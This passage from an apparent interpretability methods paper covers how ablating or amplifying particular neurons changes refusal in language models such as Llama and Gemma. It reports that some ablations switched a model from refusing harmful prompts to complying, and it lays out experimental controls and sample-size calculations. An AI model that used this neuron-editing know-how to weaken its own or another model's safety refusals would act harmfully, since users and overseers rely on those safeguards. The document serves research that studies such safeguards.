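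Rushing and Nanda found the same kind of compensation when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, and traced some of it to individual neurons. For one ablated head in Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of tokens. A fixed list of suppressive neurons could therefore miss many of those that matter for a particular request.

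The amount of compensation also varied greatly between tokens. For some, later parts of the model overcorrected, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. An ablation that increases refusals might therefore reflect overcorrection rather than the removal of a suppressor.

A researcher can separate these cases by amplifying the neurons twice, once with the outputs of all later layers held at their normal values and once with those outputs free to change.

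| Later layers held fixed | Later layers free to respond | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakens | Refusal weakens | The neurons push against refusal, and the effect survives |
| Refusal weakens | No change | The neurons push against refusal, but later layers compensate |
| No change | Refusal weakens | The effect depends on later layers |
| Refusal strengthens | Refusal weakens | Later layers reverse the direct push |

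Only the first two results support direct suppression. In the second case, amplifying the neurons alone poses little risk, but amplifying them while ablating the neurons that compensate might weaken refusal. The third result is compatible with indirect suppression, such as a neuron switching off an attention head. To show indirect suppression, a researcher would have to find the later component responsible and hold only its output fixed.

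### Checks on the measurement

The controls so far depend on the measured refusal rate being correct. The table lists ways this rate can be misleading and the results that should make a researcher doubt a claim of suppression.

| Possible problem | Check | Result that counts against suppression |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Test fluency, knowledge and reasoning at every factor | Refusal changes only when ability also falls |
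| A change in all refusals | Add harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones | Refusals change equally on both |
| Answers cut short | Let the model finish | The effect disappears in full answers |
| Answers a program can't read | Count them at every factor and score them another way | The effect disappears after rescoring |
| Borderline answers | Grade how harmful each answer is | Answers cross a threshold without becoming more usable |
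| Judge errors | Compare the judge with human labels at every factor | The judge's errors change enough to explain the effect |

#### Damage and over-refusal

A damaged model can look safe because it says nothing useful, or unsafe because text that no longer contains a refusal may count as compliance. When Liu and colleagues ablated 1,000 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, the model switched to compliance on all 12 prompts it had refused, but about half of its answers were garbled. With 50 neurons ablated, it switched on only five.

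SteerScope uses a score that makes this kind of failure harder to miss. A judge gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, relevance and fluency. The total is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A garbled answer that expresses the concept perfectly gets zero overall if its fluency rating is zero, whereas an ordinary average could still give it 1.33.

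Safety tests could use a similar rule by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it. The model would get a point only if it both refused the harmful request and gave a useful answer to the harmless one. A model that refused everything, complied with everything or produced nonsense would score zero.

Amplifying neurons will probably reduce some of the model's abilities. Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. As steering got stronger, its intended effect and its side effects generally increased together. None of the activation steering methods had a stronger effect than their main prompting method without also causing more side effects. Researchers should therefore report ability at every amplification factor, not just the one with the best safety result, and should choose that factor using different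 prompts from those used to report the results.

When an edit lowers the model's ability, comparing the selected neurons with random neurons that cause equal damage is more informative than scaling both sets by the same factor. Kong and colleagues made this comparison for grammar. For refusal, a researcher could amplify random neurons until the model's perplexity and exam scores match those of the edited model. If refusals fall equally in both models, damage is enough to explain the result.

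#### Judges that make different mistakes at different factors

A judge with high overall accuracy can still create a spurious effect if its mistakes depend on the intervention. In *Week 2*, Nguyen compared GPT-4o's binary verdicts with human labels for 25 harmful requests at three scaling factors. The verdicts and labels disagreed on 11 answers, and in 10 of these GPT-4o had called a harmful answer safe. Agreement was lowest with the H-Neurons off, when the answers had the longest disclaimers.

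For example, suppose 40% of answers are harmful at every factor, and the judge misses a quarter of the harmful ones when disclaimers are long but only a tenth when they are short. The measured rate will be 30% with long disclaimers and 36% with short ones, a 6-point rise even though the true rate hasn't changed. Human labels from the unmodified model alone wouldn't reveal this.

A judge can also miss the same failures as the method that selected the neurons. Eswar and colleagues chose rows using words that open refusals, then measured refusal with a classifier that is sensitive to similar wording. If an edited model opened its answer like a refusal and then complied, the classifier might still count the answer as a refusal. They argue that this is unlikely because their edits for hate and crime also produced refusal rates of 76–98% on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 45 categories.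 But this mainly shows that the edits work on new topics. They acknowledge that a judge trained on more varied refusals would be a better check. People should also read a sample of complete answers.

### A direct test of negative-coefficient neurons

With these controls, a fairly simple experiment could test whether amplifying negative-coefficient neurons makes a model safer. It would compare four groups:

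- neurons with negative coefficients in the H-Neurons classifier;
- neurons with positive coefficients, which are the H-Neurons;
- at least 19 random sets, matched to each selected group by number, layer and the usual size of their contributions;
- neurons chosen because their activation times output weights pushes against refusal at the start of answers to harmful requests.

The researcher would refit the classifier on several samples of the training data and keep only neurons whose coefficients have a consistent sign. They would use a separate set of prompts to identify which neurons push against refusal. They would then scale each group by factors of −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 and test the model on harmful requests, similar harmless requests and a few tests of general ability. Prompts with false premises, misleading context and mistaken objections would show whether any effect extends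 beyond refusal. For the false-premise test, the researcher should also include correct premises and choose the fourth group by its push towards "Yes" instead of against refusal.

The table gives the expected change in harmful compliance after tripling each group.

| Hypothesis | Negative coefficients | Positive coefficients | Matched random | Push against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coefficient's sign shows which way a neuron pushes | Falls | Rises | No change | Rises |
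| Only the direction of the contribution matters | Depends on the group's total push | Depends on the group's total push | No change | Rises |
| Any disturbance weakens refusal | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises about as much |
| Later layers compensate | Little change | Little change | No change | Little change unless later layers stay fixed |

The fourth group checks whether the experiment can detect suppression. If amplifying neurons that clearly write against refusal has no effect, a null result for the negative-coefficient neurons isn't very informative.

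The first two hypotheses could make the same prediction about amplifying all negative-coefficient neurons together if most of them push towards refusal. To tell the hypotheses apart, a researcher can amplify the neurons that push towards refusal separately from those that push against it. If the coefficient's sign determines the effect, amplifying either group should reduce harmful compliance. If the contribution determines it, amplifying the first group should reduce compliance and amplifying the second should increase it.

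Nguyen's results suggest that the positive-coefficient neurons might increase the severity of harmful answers more than their number. The main outcome should therefore be a graded measure, such as the share of answers with usable harmful content. The researcher should choose this measure in advance because, with several groups, factors and scoring rules to choose from, at least one comparison is likely to look significant by chance.

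### How many prompts the test needs

Small changes in compliance take a surprisingly large number of prompts to detect. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers rises from 30% to 33%, about what Nguyen measured with full-length answers. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using the usual 5% significance level. If the normal and amplified models answer different prompts, the number needed for each is

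n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.0009, or about 3,750 prompts for each model.

Giving both models the same prompts is more efficient, because some requests are much easier to refuse than others and pairing removes that variation. The number then depends on f, the share of prompts whose label changes, and d, the difference in rates:

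n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − d²) / d²

In Nguyen's data, 22.2% of the labels changed between factors of 0 and 3, so f = 0.222. With d = 0.03, the test needs about 1,930 prompts.

He used 500 prompts. Of these, 111 changed label, and the totals imply that 63 went from safe to harmful and 48 from harmful to safe. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the result isn't significant. But even if amplification did make the model more harmful by 3 points, a test with 500 prompts would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it, so the null result is weak evidence of no effect.

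Several details of the design change these numbers:

- **Sampling noise.** Some labels change only because the model samples its answers. If choosing the most likely token each time reduced the share of changes to 12%, about 1,040 prompts would be enough.
- **A change in the random neurons.** If the selected neurons raise harmful answers by 3 points and random ones raise them by 1, the difference to detect is only 2 points. With 22.2% of labels differing between the two groups, this takes about 4,340 prompts.
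- **Several comparisons.** Dividing the 5% significance level equally among three main comparisons raises the requirement from 1,930 to about 2,570.
- **Repeated requests.** Nguyen put each of 100 requests into five templates, so the 500 prompts weren't fully independent. If the changes within a request have a correlation of 0.2, the required number is 1 + (4 × 0.2) = 1.8 times as large, or about 3,470.

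Putting the 390 harmful requests from Gao and colleagues into five templates would give 1,950 prompts, slightly more than the basic requirement but well short of the number adjusted for repeated requests. Adding new requests would help more than adding templates, and would also allow a better comparison between kinds of harm. In Nguyen's data, compliance rose with the factor for economic harm but fell for sexual content. Each category had only 50 prompts, so it's hard to tell whether that difference is real.

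To claim that amplification has no important effect, a researcher should decide beforehand what size of change would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that range. If the range is ±2 points, getting a confidence interval of that width takes about 2,130 independent paired prompts, and even then the interval would fit within the range only if the measured change were almost exactly zero.
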